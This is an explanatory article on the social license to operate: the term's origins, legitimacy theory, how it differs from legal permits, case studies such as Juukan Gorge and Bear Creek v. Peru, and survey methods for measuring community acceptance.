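# Social license to operate and the public legitimacy of hazardous industries

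## What is a social license to operate, and where did the idea come from?

A social license to operate, or social license, is the continuing, informal acceptance of a project, company or industry by the people it affects. Unlike a legal license, which consists of the permits and approvals that a government grants under law, a social license is a metaphor. No office issues it, and the people who give it can take it back. Writers mostly apply the term to mines, pipelines, logging, chemical plants and power stations, whose neighbors bear risks that distant customers and shareholders do not.

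Suppose a company wants to mine copper in a valley. It has a mining lease, a water permit and an approved environmental assessment, but the only road to the pit runs through a village. The villagers expect the mine to foul their stream, and they first heard of it when the survey trucks arrived, so they block the road with tractors. The company has every permit it needs, but it can't move ore out of the valley because it lacks a social license, which is the local community's acceptance of the mine.

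The villagers are the mine's host community, meaning the people who live near a facility and bear its local effects. *Social Licence to Operate*, a 2024 reading guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines a social license by the approval of host communities, and adds that some writers extend it to everyone with a stake in the project, including national and international campaign groups. The *Glossary of terms* from the University of Queensland's Sustainable Minerals Institute stresses that people grant acceptance continually, so a company has to keep earning it. Where a host community ends is often unclear. In *What does it mean to have social licence?*, an essay for a Canadian clean-water group, Mattson and Willis ask whether a dam needs acceptance only from people near the construction site or from every community on the watershed. A town forty miles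 downstream of the copper mine would probably object to the company deciding whether the town's acceptance is needed.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the belief among affected people that an organization's activity is proper and its power is justified. It is one reason people accept a mine, but they may also leave the road to it unblocked because they are poor or afraid, so it is easy to mistake quiet for legitimacy. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, warns that although protest shows that a social license is missing, a lack of protest does not show that one exists.

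Most researchers take their definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who in 1995 called it "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organization does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some society. By this definition, legitimacy depends on what people think, so an organization can have it without deserving it. In a 2016 review, *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues dropped the word "desirable" to keep legitimacy separate from reputation and status, since people can find a company appropriate without admiring it.

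In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) divided legitimacy into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A shopkeeper in the valley may accept a mine because miners buy lunch. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the activity is right, as when a neighbor who gains nothing accepts the mine because the company asked the village first and pays for the damage it does. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity. In a town that has had a pit for a hundred years, people understand what it is for, and nobody thinks to ask whether it should exist. A new industry starts without this taken-for-granted acceptance, which Deephouse and colleagues consider more secure than being examined and approved, because people who are still examining an organization can still reject it.

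Complaints against an organization also differ in kind. One villager might object that a mining company never delivered the jobs it promised, and another that nobody should dig up a burial ground, however well they run the mine. Deephouse and colleagues, following a distinction from the 1980s, call the first a performance challenge and the second a value challenge. A company can meet a performance challenge by showing that it is competent, but a value challenge calls for reassurance about its character and sense of responsibility, which more hiring would not provide.

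Companies in hazardous industries also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of an offshore oil platform, for example, sets out what could catch fire, what would stop the fire from spreading, and which tests support these claims.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. A developer might promise to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back until it has safeguards that match the risk. The framework sets procedures for models the developer may not have built yet, while a safety case is an argument that one system is safe in one setting. Neither document is a social license, since people could believe everything in a safety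 case and still not want the plant near their homes.

### Cooney, Moore and the earlier uses

Most writers trace the phrase "social license to operate" to a talk at the World Bank in Washington in March 1997 by Jim Cooney, director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney said that a mining company needed both a legal license from the government and the support of local communities, who could grant or withhold an unwritten license of their own. A project without that support risked conflict and delay. Two months later the phrase came up again at a World Bank meeting on mines and communities in Quito, Ecuador.

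Mining companies had reason to listen. In 1996 toxic mud from one of Placer Dome's mines in the Philippines poured into a river and buried a village, and a Roper poll that year ranked mining last among 24 American industries, below tobacco. Cooney later gave a more general reason in The Canadian Press' *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016), saying that local communities had become better at stopping projects, partly because the internet let them form alliances with campaign groups and academics. Companies therefore faced what Cooney called a "two-track approval process", in which they needed both a government permit and a social license.

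Other writers credit Henson Moore, head of the American Forest and Paper Association, who used the phrase in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996, five months before Cooney's talk. Frank Vanclay, who studies the social impacts of large projects at the University of Groningen, named Moore as the first user in the 2024 IAIA guide, but the 2026 paper drops that claim. Moore had used the phrase as though readers already knew it, and in a 2018 letter he told Vanclay that he had not invented it and could not remember where he got it.

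Vanclay then searched academic databases and newspaper archives and found an older, unrelated sense of "social licence": the latitude people give a drunk or a clown to misbehave. The earliest match for the full modern phrase was in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis on education, which she defended in November 1995. She wrote that a broad social understanding of what colleges are for gives them "something like a social license to operate" beyond their legal charters. In June 1996 John Colligan, a Shell director, listed the loss of a company's "social licence to operate" among the possible indirect costs to a business. That August Don Argus, the managing director of National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on theirs.

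All three used the phrase before October 1996, and none of them presented it as new, so neither Moore nor Cooney was the first to use it. Cooney may still have come up with it independently, which would not be surprising, since "social license" is an obvious counterpart to "legal license". Cooney also helped make the phrase popular among miners.

Even in mining, someone had used the term publicly before the Washington meeting. On December 28, 1996, *The Weekend Australian* reported an interview with Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, about the Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea. Sediment had built up along the river system below the mine, and that June, after long litigation, BHP had settled out of court with the landholders. Ellis said that any company had to gain a "social licence", or broad community consent, to operate successfully, and admitted that BHP had made a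 mistake. The company had talked to the people where the sediment was worst, he said, but "we hadn't listened to them carefully enough". He blamed poor management of BHP's existing policy rather than the policy itself.

### Two possible sources

Vanclay could not find out who coined the phrase, but proposes two places where the idea took shape. People in both places spoke of a "licence to operate", without the word "social".

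One is an inquiry called Tomorrow's Company, which the Royal Society of Arts in London ran from 1993 to 1995 to ask what would make British businesses succeed over the long term. Its final report used "licence to operate" 14 times, and the term clearly meant more than a permit, since companies had to keep public confidence in the legitimacy of what they did. The report contrasted this attitude with that of "yesterday's companies", which still believed that the law adequately described what the public would accept. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, had made the commercial case in a paper of March 1993. He wrote that every business gets its license from the community, and that a dissatisfied community may decide to regulate, so a business that can show good results has a better chance of avoiding regulation.

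The other is Responsible Care, a voluntary code of conduct that began in the Canadian chemical industry and was adopted by the main American trade association in 1988. Brad Gentry, a Yale academic who was among the first to use "social license to operate" in print, recalled hearing the phrase from chemical companies that were trying to improve their standing with their neighbors, because bad standing led to protests and closures. Written records fit his recollection fairly well. The British firm ICI set up a community team on Teesside in 1991, and by June 1993 the *Financial Times* was reporting that one of the team's aims was "to protect and develop licence to operate". In 1996 Simon de Bree, president of the European Chemical Industry Council, said that the industry's poor image made it harder to find land, obtain permits and use new technologies.

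Vanclay thinks it quite likely that the London inquiry spread the idea around the world, but the evidence is thin. Of 330 articles from the 1990s that mentioned Tomorrow's Company, only 21 also mentioned a "licence to operate". Nothing connects the inquiry to Hamrick's thesis, which drew on American sociologists who had written about the "charter" that society gives its schools. Goyder also disclaimed the idea, recalling in an October 2025 email that he had heard it in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP. Malpas had said that it was often used in the extractive industries and deserved wider use. This account rests on Goyder's memory of a conversation 33 years earlier, which Malpas, who has since died, cannot confirm. If Goyder's memory is right, the inquiry borrowed the idea from oil and mining executives, who were talking about it years before Cooney's speech.

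### A company's risk, and then an opponent's argument

The oldest known example of the phrase comes from a thesis about colleges rather than from a company, but businesspeople spread it, and they mostly used it to describe a danger to themselves. Colligan counted a lost social license as a cost, alongside damage to corporate reputation. According to the Canadian Mining Hall of Fame, Cooney's main task at Placer Dome was to assess and help manage the social and political risks around the company's mines. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney (2017) traces the concept's beginnings to that work.

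Early writers on mining were just as frank. Joyce and Thomson (2000), in *Earning a social licence to operate*, compared social conflict to the environmental liabilities that had caught companies unprepared in the 1970s. They pointed to the forced closure of the Bougainville copper mine and called the social license the principal tool for managing such risks. Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, regard the concept as colonial and emphasize Cooney's concern that communities with "influential allies abroad" could damage a company's finances and reputation. They repeat the mistaken date of 1997 for the coinage, but they agree with the industry's own account that companies wanted the phrase to help manage risk.

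Concern about risk could still change what a company did. In 1997 the Canadian forestry firm MacMillan Bloedel hired a chief executive who had previously run Manville, a company nearly ruined by asbestos. He ordered a review of the firm's logging, partly to improve its "social licence". Managers looked for a definition but, one of them told the *Globe and Mail*, "could not find one, so we made one up". They defined it as meeting social expectations beyond what the law required. The firm later reconsidered clearcutting, and Greenpeace, which had been its adversary, toasted it with champagne.

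Opponents of projects later took up the phrase. According to Mattson and Willis, mining and energy companies first hired consultants to help them earn a social license. Community groups then noticed the term and gave it their own meaning, citing the lack of a social license as a reason to oppose a project. Companies found this objection awkward to dismiss because they had promoted the term themselves. By 2016 it was widespread in Canada's arguments over oil pipelines, although Cooney had been thinking of mines in developing countries.

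People on the other side of those arguments give the same account, but regret what happened. Dwight Newman complained in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, that the idea was becoming "a new source of power for activists". *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) describes "no social licence" as an effective rallying cry for blocking projects, and objects that some people now expect regulators to earn a social license as well. The campaign group and its critics agree on the order of events, so that order is probably right.

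Companies and their opponents disagree about what "license" means. David Bursey, a regulatory lawyer, told The Canadian Press that companies usually mean goodwill and "don't actually mean permission", while opponents prefer to interpret it as consent. That is a fair description of the pipeline dispute, but companies have not always used the word so loosely. In 1996, *The Weekend Australian* reported Ellis speaking of broad community consent, and Cooney's definition includes a specific contract setting out what the community will receive.

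## How does a social license differ from a regulator's permit?

A regulator's permit is a legal license that an official grants on a particular date, under a particular law, with written conditions. A social license has none of these features.

| | Legal license | Social license |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A government body named in law | The host community and, on wider definitions, anyone else the project affects |
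| By what criteria | Written standards, such as a limit on pollutants | Unwritten expectations, which vary from place to place |
| In what form | A document with conditions | No document; people show acceptance by what they say and do |
| For how long | A fixed term, or until someone revokes it | As long as people go on accepting the project |
| Who can revoke it | The agency, a higher authority or a court, by a set procedure | The people who gave it, at any time |
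| What appeal exists | Administrative review, the courts and sometimes an international tribunal | None; the company can only try to win people back |

The law designates which ministry may grant a mining lease, but it doesn't define whose acceptance counts toward a social license, and even the company may be unsure. When the Canadian company Bear Creek applied for rights to a silver deposit in southern Peru in 2006, it listed five communities as directly affected and 21 as indirectly affected. Ten years later, its chief operating officer listed four as directly affected and 32 as indirectly affected, according to the record in *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Perú* (2017), a ruling from ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes.

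The criteria for a social license are looser than those for a permit. An inspector can test whether a factory's wastewater meets its permit. The expectations behind a social license range from worker safety to cultural sensitivity, according to *Social licence to operate and impact assessment* (2014), and companies can define them to suit themselves or leave them vague. There is also no official audit. Bear Creek's chief executive testified that a social license involved no "formal authorization process", as Peru's lawyers noted in a brief archived by italaw. Companies and communities sometimes sign agreements, but these only record what people accepted at the time.

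A permit usually remains valid when local opinion changes, and an agency must follow a procedure to cancel it. Residents can withdraw a social license without following a procedure or explaining why. They may also disagree, so people on one side of a river may accept a company while those on the other side block its road.

The main difference is that a company can appeal the loss of a permit to a court, but not the loss of a social license. When Peru revoked Bear Creek's mining rights, the company won in a Lima court and then before an international tribunal, but neither could require people living nearby to support the mine.

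Some governments are blurring the distinction. Glückler and Gutiérrez (2025), in *Social license to operate*, report that Chile and Argentina have started to write social license into laws and bills. A legal duty would give communities something to enforce, but *Social licence to operate and impact assessment* warns that consultation rules can crowd out trust and goodwill. For example, a company may hold only as many public meetings as the law requires.

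### Three licenses at fourteen pulp mills

The best-known account of how the two licenses interact comes from a study of the pulp and paper industry. In *Social License and Environmental Protection* (a 2002 working paper, published as a journal article in 2004), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied why some companies pollute less than the law allows. They argued that a company operates under three licenses at once: a regulatory (legal) license, a social license, and an economic license, which consists of the demands of customers, lenders and shareholders.

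The researchers chose pulp mills because they were a hard test. Mills sell a commodity in a crowded market and are only intermittently profitable, and buyers rarely pay extra for cleaner pulp, so environmental managers struggle to get funding. The researchers picked 15 mills that used the same production technology, in Washington state, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand, but one closed, leaving 14. They deliberately included some mills with excellent reputations and some without, rather than sampling at random. They conducted about 70 interviews, mostly with mill managers and head offices, but also with regulators and environmental activists.

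Most of the mills did more than the law required. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, two standard measures of water pollution averaged 38% and 36% of the legal limit. Part of this gap was a margin of safety to avoid exceeding the limit, so not all of it is evidence of a social license.

Spending on odor control is better evidence. One mill paid $13 million for an odor control system that no law required, and complaints fell from 300–350 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview. "The driver is to pacify the community," the mill's staff said. A mill in Georgia spent money on the color of its wastewater, although its permit did not cover color. Another mill, beside a busy highway, worried about its steam plume, which was 99.5% water and harmless but looked bad to thousands of motorists.

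Gunningham and colleagues found that each license could tighten the others:

- **Social pressure tightened the law.** After scientists found dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, in shellfish near British Columbia's pulp mills in 1988, Greenpeace and worried consumers pushed the province into stricter rules. By 1998 the province's highest-emitting mill released about 0.7 kilograms of chlorinated compounds per ton of pulp, compared with 6 kilograms for the worst mill in 1991.
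- **The law strengthened social pressure.** New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals challenge a mill's permit and hold up new projects, possibly for years. One mill received 169 submissions and faced 32 speakers at a public hearing. In British Columbia, the government published an environmental scorecard, and one manager found the resulting public pressure more demanding than the regulators.
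- **Social pressure reached customers.** Greenpeace organized a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and some buyers began to ask Canadian mills for chlorine-free pulp. An American mill whose pulp went into diapers cut its emissions far below those of its American peers because European customers were worried about dioxin.
- **The market usually held spending back.** A Canadian firm invested early in chlorine-free technology, but buyers would not pay more for the pulp. The mill lost money, the company replaced its managing director, and other managers treated it as a lesson in what not to do.

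A good social license could also lead regulators to relax the terms of the legal one. At one contaminated site, regulators were reluctant to approve a company's cleanup plan until environmental groups took the company's side. The resulting settlement, which avoided a lawsuit, saved the company millions of dollars.

The researchers had no way to measure social pressure, which weakens the study. They relied largely on managers' own accounts of their motives, and a manager would probably rather say that a new scrubber was installed for the neighbors' benefit than to avoid a fine. A comparison of two mills in the same American state helps, because the same agencies enforced the same laws at both. The cleaner mill stood on a city waterfront in full view of downtown offices. The dirtier one was the main employer in a remote company town, even though its corporate owner had more money to spend.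 This is consistent with neighbors making the difference, but the comparison covers only one pair of mills.

In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, the same team (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) gave regulation most of the credit for the industry's progress. They concluded that tighter rules and political pressure had brought large improvements at nearly all of the mills over three decades, and that social pressure and management style helped explain the differences that remained. Less conspicuous businesses may feel even less social pressure. For *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, researchers interviewed the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers and found that social license pressure was generally weak, while regulation remained essential.

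A pulp mill is large, visible and smelly, so its neighbors know when to complain. Gunningham and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily organize against a harm they cannot detect or trace to its source. Even the dioxin in the shellfish drew public protest only because people had already heard that dioxin was dangerous.

### Esquel and Juukan Gorge

John Morrison, in IHRB's *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License* (2014), divides the licenses differently, into political, legal and social. Adding a political license fits the case of Esquel, a town in Argentina's Chubut province where the authorities firmly supported El Desquite, a proposed gold mine.

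Residents of Esquel wanted to know which chemicals the mine would use. According to Glückler and Gutiérrez, both the company and the government refused to show them the environmental impact assessment, and the provincial government said it was "too technical" for them to understand. In a 2003 referendum, 81% voted against the mine. The vote had no legal force, but it stopped the project, and the province then banned open-pit mining. The company had treated official support as sufficient. Social pressure tightened the legal license, as it did in British Columbia, but here it ruled out a whole method of mining.

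In 2013 a state minister gave the mining company Rio Tinto consent, under the Aboriginal Heritage Act of 1972, to destroy two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia that stood in the way of an expanding iron ore mine. The company also had a signed agreement with the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. In 2014 archaeologists on a salvage dig found that people had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years. They also found a 4,000-year-old belt of plaited human hair, with DNA that tied it to the present-day owners. The Act offered no way to reopen the minister's decision in light of this evidence, and Rio Tinto blew up the shelters in May 2020.

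The company had acted lawfully, but it soon faced a parliamentary inquiry. Rio Tinto told the inquiry that it had considered four designs for the pit and had not shown the owners the three that would have spared the shelters. The board first cut executives' bonuses. Large shareholders thought this far too lenient, and in September 2020 the company announced that its chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, and two other senior executives would leave. The chairman stepped down in 2022.

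Western Australia brought a new heritage law into force in July 2023, then announced its repeal about five weeks later after farmers and other landowners objected. The state went back to its 1972 Act, amended so that companies must report new information about a site and traditional owners can ask a tribunal to review a minister's consent. Previously, only the landholder could ask for a review.

The people of Esquel withheld their acceptance before anyone dug a pit. At Juukan Gorge, most of the outrage came after the blast, when it could force executives out but could not restore the shelters. A social license is poor protection against sudden, permanent harm because the public may not hear about the danger until it is too late to object.

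### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples, unlike other host communities, have a claim to free, prior and informed consent. Under this standard in indigenous rights law, consent must be sought without coercion, before a decision and with full information. The agreement at Juukan Gorge shows why full information matters, since the owners did not know that the company could have built its mine without destroying the shelters.

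The standard has several sources in international law (Mondaq, 2026). Article 32 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to consult indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands, but the declaration is not a binding treaty. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) (1989) binds the few countries that have ratified it, but its provision on mining requires consultation rather than consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), holding that states must consult indigenous and tribal peoples about projects on their traditional territory and obtain their consent where the effects would be significant.

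A social license has no such basis. IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018) describes it as "not a legal requirement", so a company doesn't break the law merely by operating without one. Anyone can therefore withhold it, for any reason. The villagers in the copper valley can reject the mine because of the dust, the traffic or the way the chief executive treats them. But if they are not an indigenous people, nobody has to seek their consent under this standard, and their refusal counts only if they can make it expensive for the company or awkward for the government.

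Indigenous communities can insist on being consulted, and a court may stop a project until the government consults them. Guatemala's courts suspended the license for a gold project owned by an American company, Kappes, Cassiday & Associates, because the government had not consulted indigenous communities before issuing it. The company took Guatemala to arbitration. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Investors, States, and Local Communities*, the tribunal held in December 2025 that Convention 169 gives communities no veto but requires a government to consult them before it grants a license. The government must talk to the communities' proper representatives and hold a real dialogue, not just hand out information. Mondaq's *Third-Party Funding and Confidentiality in Investment Arbitration* reports that the tribunal found some treaty breaches but awarded no damages to the company, which had sought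 about $500 million.

Whether an indigenous community can block a project depends on which law applies. Under Convention 169, as the Guatemala tribunal read it, a government that has consulted properly may approve a mine even if the community objects. Under *Saramaka*, it may not approve a project with significant effects unless the community agrees.

Companies have tended to prefer the vaguer idea of a social license to that of consent. In *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* (Carnegie Council, 2008), Keith Slack of the charity Oxfam America observed that companies happily talked about a social license but were rarely willing to equate it with consent, because that would mean staying out of places where people did not want them. This is especially hard for mining companies, since they cannot move the ore. Slack argued that their fear of a veto was unfounded because the consent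 principle does not let one person block a project. This is a weak answer, because a company probably fears one objector less than a whole community that has thought about the mine and voted against it, and consent means little if that community cannot refuse.

### Bear Creek v. Peru

Foreign companies can often sue a government under an investment treaty if it takes their property without compensation. Tribunals must decide whether a company can still claim this protection after local people have rejected its project. Peru raised such a rejection as a defense against Bear Creek.

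The Santa Ana silver deposit lay near the Bolivian border on the lands of the Aymara, an indigenous people. Peru's constitution bars foreigners from holding mining rights within 50 kilometers of the border unless the government declares a public necessity. A Peruvian employee of Bear Creek acquired the concessions first, and a government decree let the company take them over in November 2007. In October 2008, protesters looted and burned a company camp and forced its community relations manager to crawl. Bear Creek withdrew for a time, then returned and held more than 130 workshops. In the spring of 2011 the protests spread across the region, and in June the government revoked the decree.

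Bear Creek claimed $522 million under the trade agreement between Canada and Peru. All three arbitrators agreed that Peru had expropriated the investment unlawfully. They disagreed about whether the company had contributed to its own loss.

The ICSID tribunal had asked both sides what the law required a company to do to obtain a social license. The majority observed that international law does not clearly define the term, although governments must consult indigenous communities with the aim of obtaining their consent. It accepted that Bear Creek could have done more. Support had come from communities that received jobs or payments, while those that objected or stayed silent had received no benefits, knew little about the project, or both. But the majority held that this did not excuse Peru, which had to show that the law required further outreach and that the lack of it had caused the unrest.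 Officials had chaired the company's workshops, approved its plan for public participation and issued a press release calling the public hearing a success. The majority reasoned that Peru, having endorsed the company's conduct for years, could not declare it inadequate in hindsight. The tribunal awarded Bear Creek $18.2 million plus interest.

Philippe Sands, the arbitrator Peru appointed, dissented in part. He wrote that the project had collapsed because the company, Bear Creek, failed to obtain a social license, and that the project's dependence on local support was "blindingly obvious". He relied heavily on Antonio Peña Jumpa, a Peruvian law professor and anthropologist, who testified that Bear Creek had worked with only five communities and left out many others in the affected area. A map shown to the tribunal marked which communities had jobs at the project, and the protesters tended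 to come from those without. The public hearing took place in Spanish rather than Aymara. The chief operating officer told Sands that he had never seen the article of Convention 169 on consultation about mining.

Sands accepted that the convention binds states rather than companies, and that Peru shared the blame. But he wrote that a government's job is not "to hold an investor's hand" and deliver a social license. He would have halved the damages to $9.1 million and made the two sides split the costs of the case.

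The map is weaker evidence than Sands suggests. Communities without jobs also feared for their water, so the map does not show which grievance led them to protest, and Peña Jumpa reported plenty of opposition in the communities that did have jobs. Bear Creek's executives replied that many of the red dots were clusters of houses belonging to communities they had consulted. Even so, the company knew from 2008 that many of its neighbors objected, and the majority excused it mainly because Peruvian officials had not complained. The officials' silence is a good reason to hold Peru to its commitments, but it does not show that the company's conduct did not contribute to the unrest.

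The missing social license may have cost Bear Creek more than the $9 million that the arbitrators disagreed about. All three arbitrators found the mine's prospects too uncertain to base the damages on its expected profits, so they awarded only what the company had spent. Sands cited the failure to obtain a social license as one reason for that uncertainty. On that view, local opposition helped reduce the value of the company's legal rights, even though it did not cancel them.

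Peru tried a similar defense against another Canadian company, Lupaka Gold, after the rural community of Parán blockaded and then took over its mine. In their brief to ICSID, Peru's lawyers argued that Lupaka had brought the conflict on itself by disregarding the need for a social license. Peru lost again, and in June 2025 the tribunal ordered it to pay $40.4 million plus interest and legal costs, according to IISD's *Acts of the rural communities are attributable to the state* (2026). The tribunal treated the blockade as Peru's own act because it found that the community exercised governmental powers over its territory under Peruvian law. Mondaq notes that this may encourage states to rethink how much self-government they allow, since a country that recognizes a community's authority over its land may have to pay when the community uses that authority to close a mine.

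## What makes communities accept or reject a project, and can acceptance be measured?

The map in the Bear Creek case could not show why people had protested. Researchers have tried to find out why people accept or oppose projects by surveying them. People who accept a project tend to think that they gain from it and that the company treats them fairly and can be trusted. It is less clear how these reasons relate to each other, or whether adding up the survey answers measures a social license.

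### Four levels of acceptance

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, published the best-known model in 2011. It has four levels, with a threshold between each level and the next.

At the lowest level, people withhold their acceptance or withdraw it. The copper mine in the valley starts here, with villagers blocking its road with tractors. To move up, the company must cross the threshold of legitimacy, which in this model means following local norms, including unwritten ones, and offering people enough to make the mine worth having. Suppose the managers visit the village council before sending more trucks, as local custom requires, and promise to hire from the village, and the villagers then move their tractors. The mine has now reached the second level, acceptance, at which people tolerate it.

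The next threshold is credibility, meaning that people believe what the company tells them. The company might sign an agreement to test the stream every month and post all the results, good and bad, on the council's door. If it keeps doing this, the villagers may reach the third level, approval, and be glad to have the mine.

The last threshold is trust, which here means a willingness to risk loss through someone else's actions. Villagers show this trust when they let the company build a waste dam upstream of their houses. A community that crosses this threshold reaches psychological identification, where people feel they partly own the project. They might defend the mine to a visiting journalist or lobby the government to extend its lease.

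A community can move down these levels as well as up. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, adopted Thomson and Boutilier's definition of a social license as a "level of approval" because it is general enough to cover many rival definitions. They also note that many writers dispute the word "license" because it implies that a company either has one or doesn't. The fixed order of the levels is harder to defend, since a villager may trust the mine's manager, whom she has known since school, long before she decides whether the valley should have a mine.

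### Turning answers into a score

Thomson and Boutilier measured the levels by writing statements about a company and asking people how strongly they agreed. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) reported on this work, which began in 2009 and included studies in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups rather than three. The resulting questionnaire has two separate components in place of credibility.

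| Component | What people believe about the company | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Economic legitimacy | It brings them benefits | Acceptance |
| Socio-political legitimacy | It acts fairly, respects the local way of life and meets expectations about its role in society | Approval |
| Interactional trust | It listens, responds and keeps its promises | Approval |
| Institutional trust | It has a lasting regard for their interests, and they for its interests | Psychological identification |

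*Social licence in natural resource dependent industries* (Dumbrell, 2022) adapted the questionnaire for farmers in southeastern Australia who have a high-pressure gas pipeline under their land. Each landholder rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or answered "unsure". One of the statements on economic legitimacy was that the community needs the pipeline company, SEA Gas, to maintain or improve its economic performance. One of the statements on interactional trust was that SEA Gas listens to local concerns.

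A landholder who answers 4, 3 and 5 to the three statements on interactional trust averages 4 for that component, and the average across all landholders is the company's score. Someone still has to decide how high a score counts as approval. Dumbrell's survey had four statements on economic legitimacy and three on interactional trust, so a plain average of all the answers would give more weight to economic legitimacy.

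Dumbrell then tested whether the answers of 126 landholders fell into the four groups that the model predicts. They did not fit well, and the model scored 0.876 on a standard index where 0.95 or more indicates a good fit. When Dumbrell grouped the answers without assuming the model, only two groups emerged. The small sample may be the reason, and other studies have supported the model, including *Measuring the extent of a Social License to Operate* (Richert, Rogers and Burton, 2015), on oil and gas in Western Australia. A buried pipeline is also an unusual case, because a farmer who receives compensation for it might well disagree that the community needs SEA Gas for its well-being and still have no objection to the pipe.

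*A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) shortened the questionnaire by repeatedly dropping statements until 12 remained whose answers moved closely together. It then compared the scores with qualitative estimates of each project's social license. Keeping such closely related statements should give a steadier score. But if all 12 answers rise and fall together, they mostly measure one general attitude to the company, and a manager can't learn much from them about whether the problem is benefits or broken promises.

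### Procedural fairness and trust

Procedural fairness is people's sense that they were heard, respected and able to influence a decision. Distributional fairness, by contrast, concerns who gains and who loses from it. Suppose a villager asks a copper company to route its trucks away from the school, and the company does so. She may feel fairly treated even if she would still rather not have a mine. If the company had settled the route before inviting her to a meeting, she would probably feel used.

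For *The paths to social licence to operate* (2014), Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang surveyed people in an Australian mining region more than once. They asked about the mine's effects on social infrastructure, such as housing and health services, the quality of people's contact with company staff, procedural fairness, trust in the company and acceptance of the mine. They found that damage to social infrastructure lowered acceptance, that good contact and fair treatment raised it, and that all three affected acceptance through trust. According to *On granting a social license to operate* (Kleene, 2020), the model also included how much contact people had, but Moffat and Zhang emphasize the quality of contact in their main findings. If they are right, a company is unlikely to gain much acceptance by holding more meetings if those meetings go badly.

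Moffat and Zhang used path analysis, which estimates the strength of each link in a chain of causes that the researcher has proposed. Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the strength of the whole chain. The following example uses invented numbers, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average answer). If residents who rate procedural fairness one standard deviation higher trust the company 0.5 standard deviations more, and residents who trust it one standard deviation more accept the mine 0.6 standard deviations more, then the indirect effect of fairness on acceptance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

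If residents who report one standard deviation more damage to housing from the mine trust the company 0.2 less, the indirect effect on acceptance is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. On these numbers, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in perceived fairness would offset that loss of acceptance, since 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. Moffat and Zhang advise companies to reduce the harm as well as treat people fairly, although a manager could conclude from this calculation that fair treatment is cheaper than building houses for the miners who push up rents.

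The calculation also assumes that fairness and trust lead to acceptance, rather than the reverse. People who already like a mine, perhaps because a daughter works there, may be quicker to call its managers fair and trustworthy. Repeating the survey helps because researchers can check whether trust at one date is associated with acceptance at a later one. But a third factor, such as the daughter's job, could still raise all the ratings. An experiment is better at ruling this out. CSIRO (2019), Australia's national science agency, later ran one that varied the information in letters about resource projects.

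Dumbrell approached the question differently, by comparing 47 cases in 25 countries. No single condition was necessary or sufficient for a company to keep or lose its social license. Companies kept it under some combination of five conditions:

- affected people gained economically, or thought that they did;
- the company consulted them adequately;
- the media paid little attention;
- there was little public protest;
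- private property rights were not well defined and enforced.

The first two conditions agree with the surveys. Little protest is a doubtful addition, since it is one of the signs people use to judge whether a company has a social license. The last condition is uncomfortable because one possible reason for it is that people with no enforceable claim to their land have less to bargain with. Dumbrell concludes that some of what decides the outcome is beyond a company's control.

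### Asking a whole country

Most early surveys covered people near a mine. *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale* (Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, 2015) instead surveyed the general public, with 5,121 respondents in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. *National level paths to the mining industry's Social Licence to Operate (SLO)* (Moffat) did the same in a 2016 survey of 1,091 Finns, because researchers had seldom studied the general public's attitudes to mining.

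National surveys need different questions from local ones, because most respondents have never met anyone from a mining company and cannot rate the quality of that contact. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the country shares the benefits of mining fairly, whether the industry deals fairly with society, and whether people have confidence in the way mining is governed. Confidence in governance is the important addition because people in a distant city, unlike villagers near a mine, cannot check the stream themselves and have to rely on an inspector.

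All three beliefs affected acceptance, partly through trust and partly directly. If the invented chain above also had a direct link of 0.1 from fairness to acceptance, the total effect would be 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The relative importance of the beliefs differed by country, so a company cannot assume that what reassures Australians will reassure Chileans. The public gave all three fairly low ratings in all three countries.

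A national survey also gives neighbors very little weight. Suppose one Australian adult in a hundred lives beside a mine. About 51 of them would appear in a sample of 5,121, and if all of them changed their answers from 4 to 1, the national average would fall by only 0.03. Wind power researchers call the resulting mismatch the "social gap". Most people like wind farms in general, but those who would live beside a particular one are often less keen.

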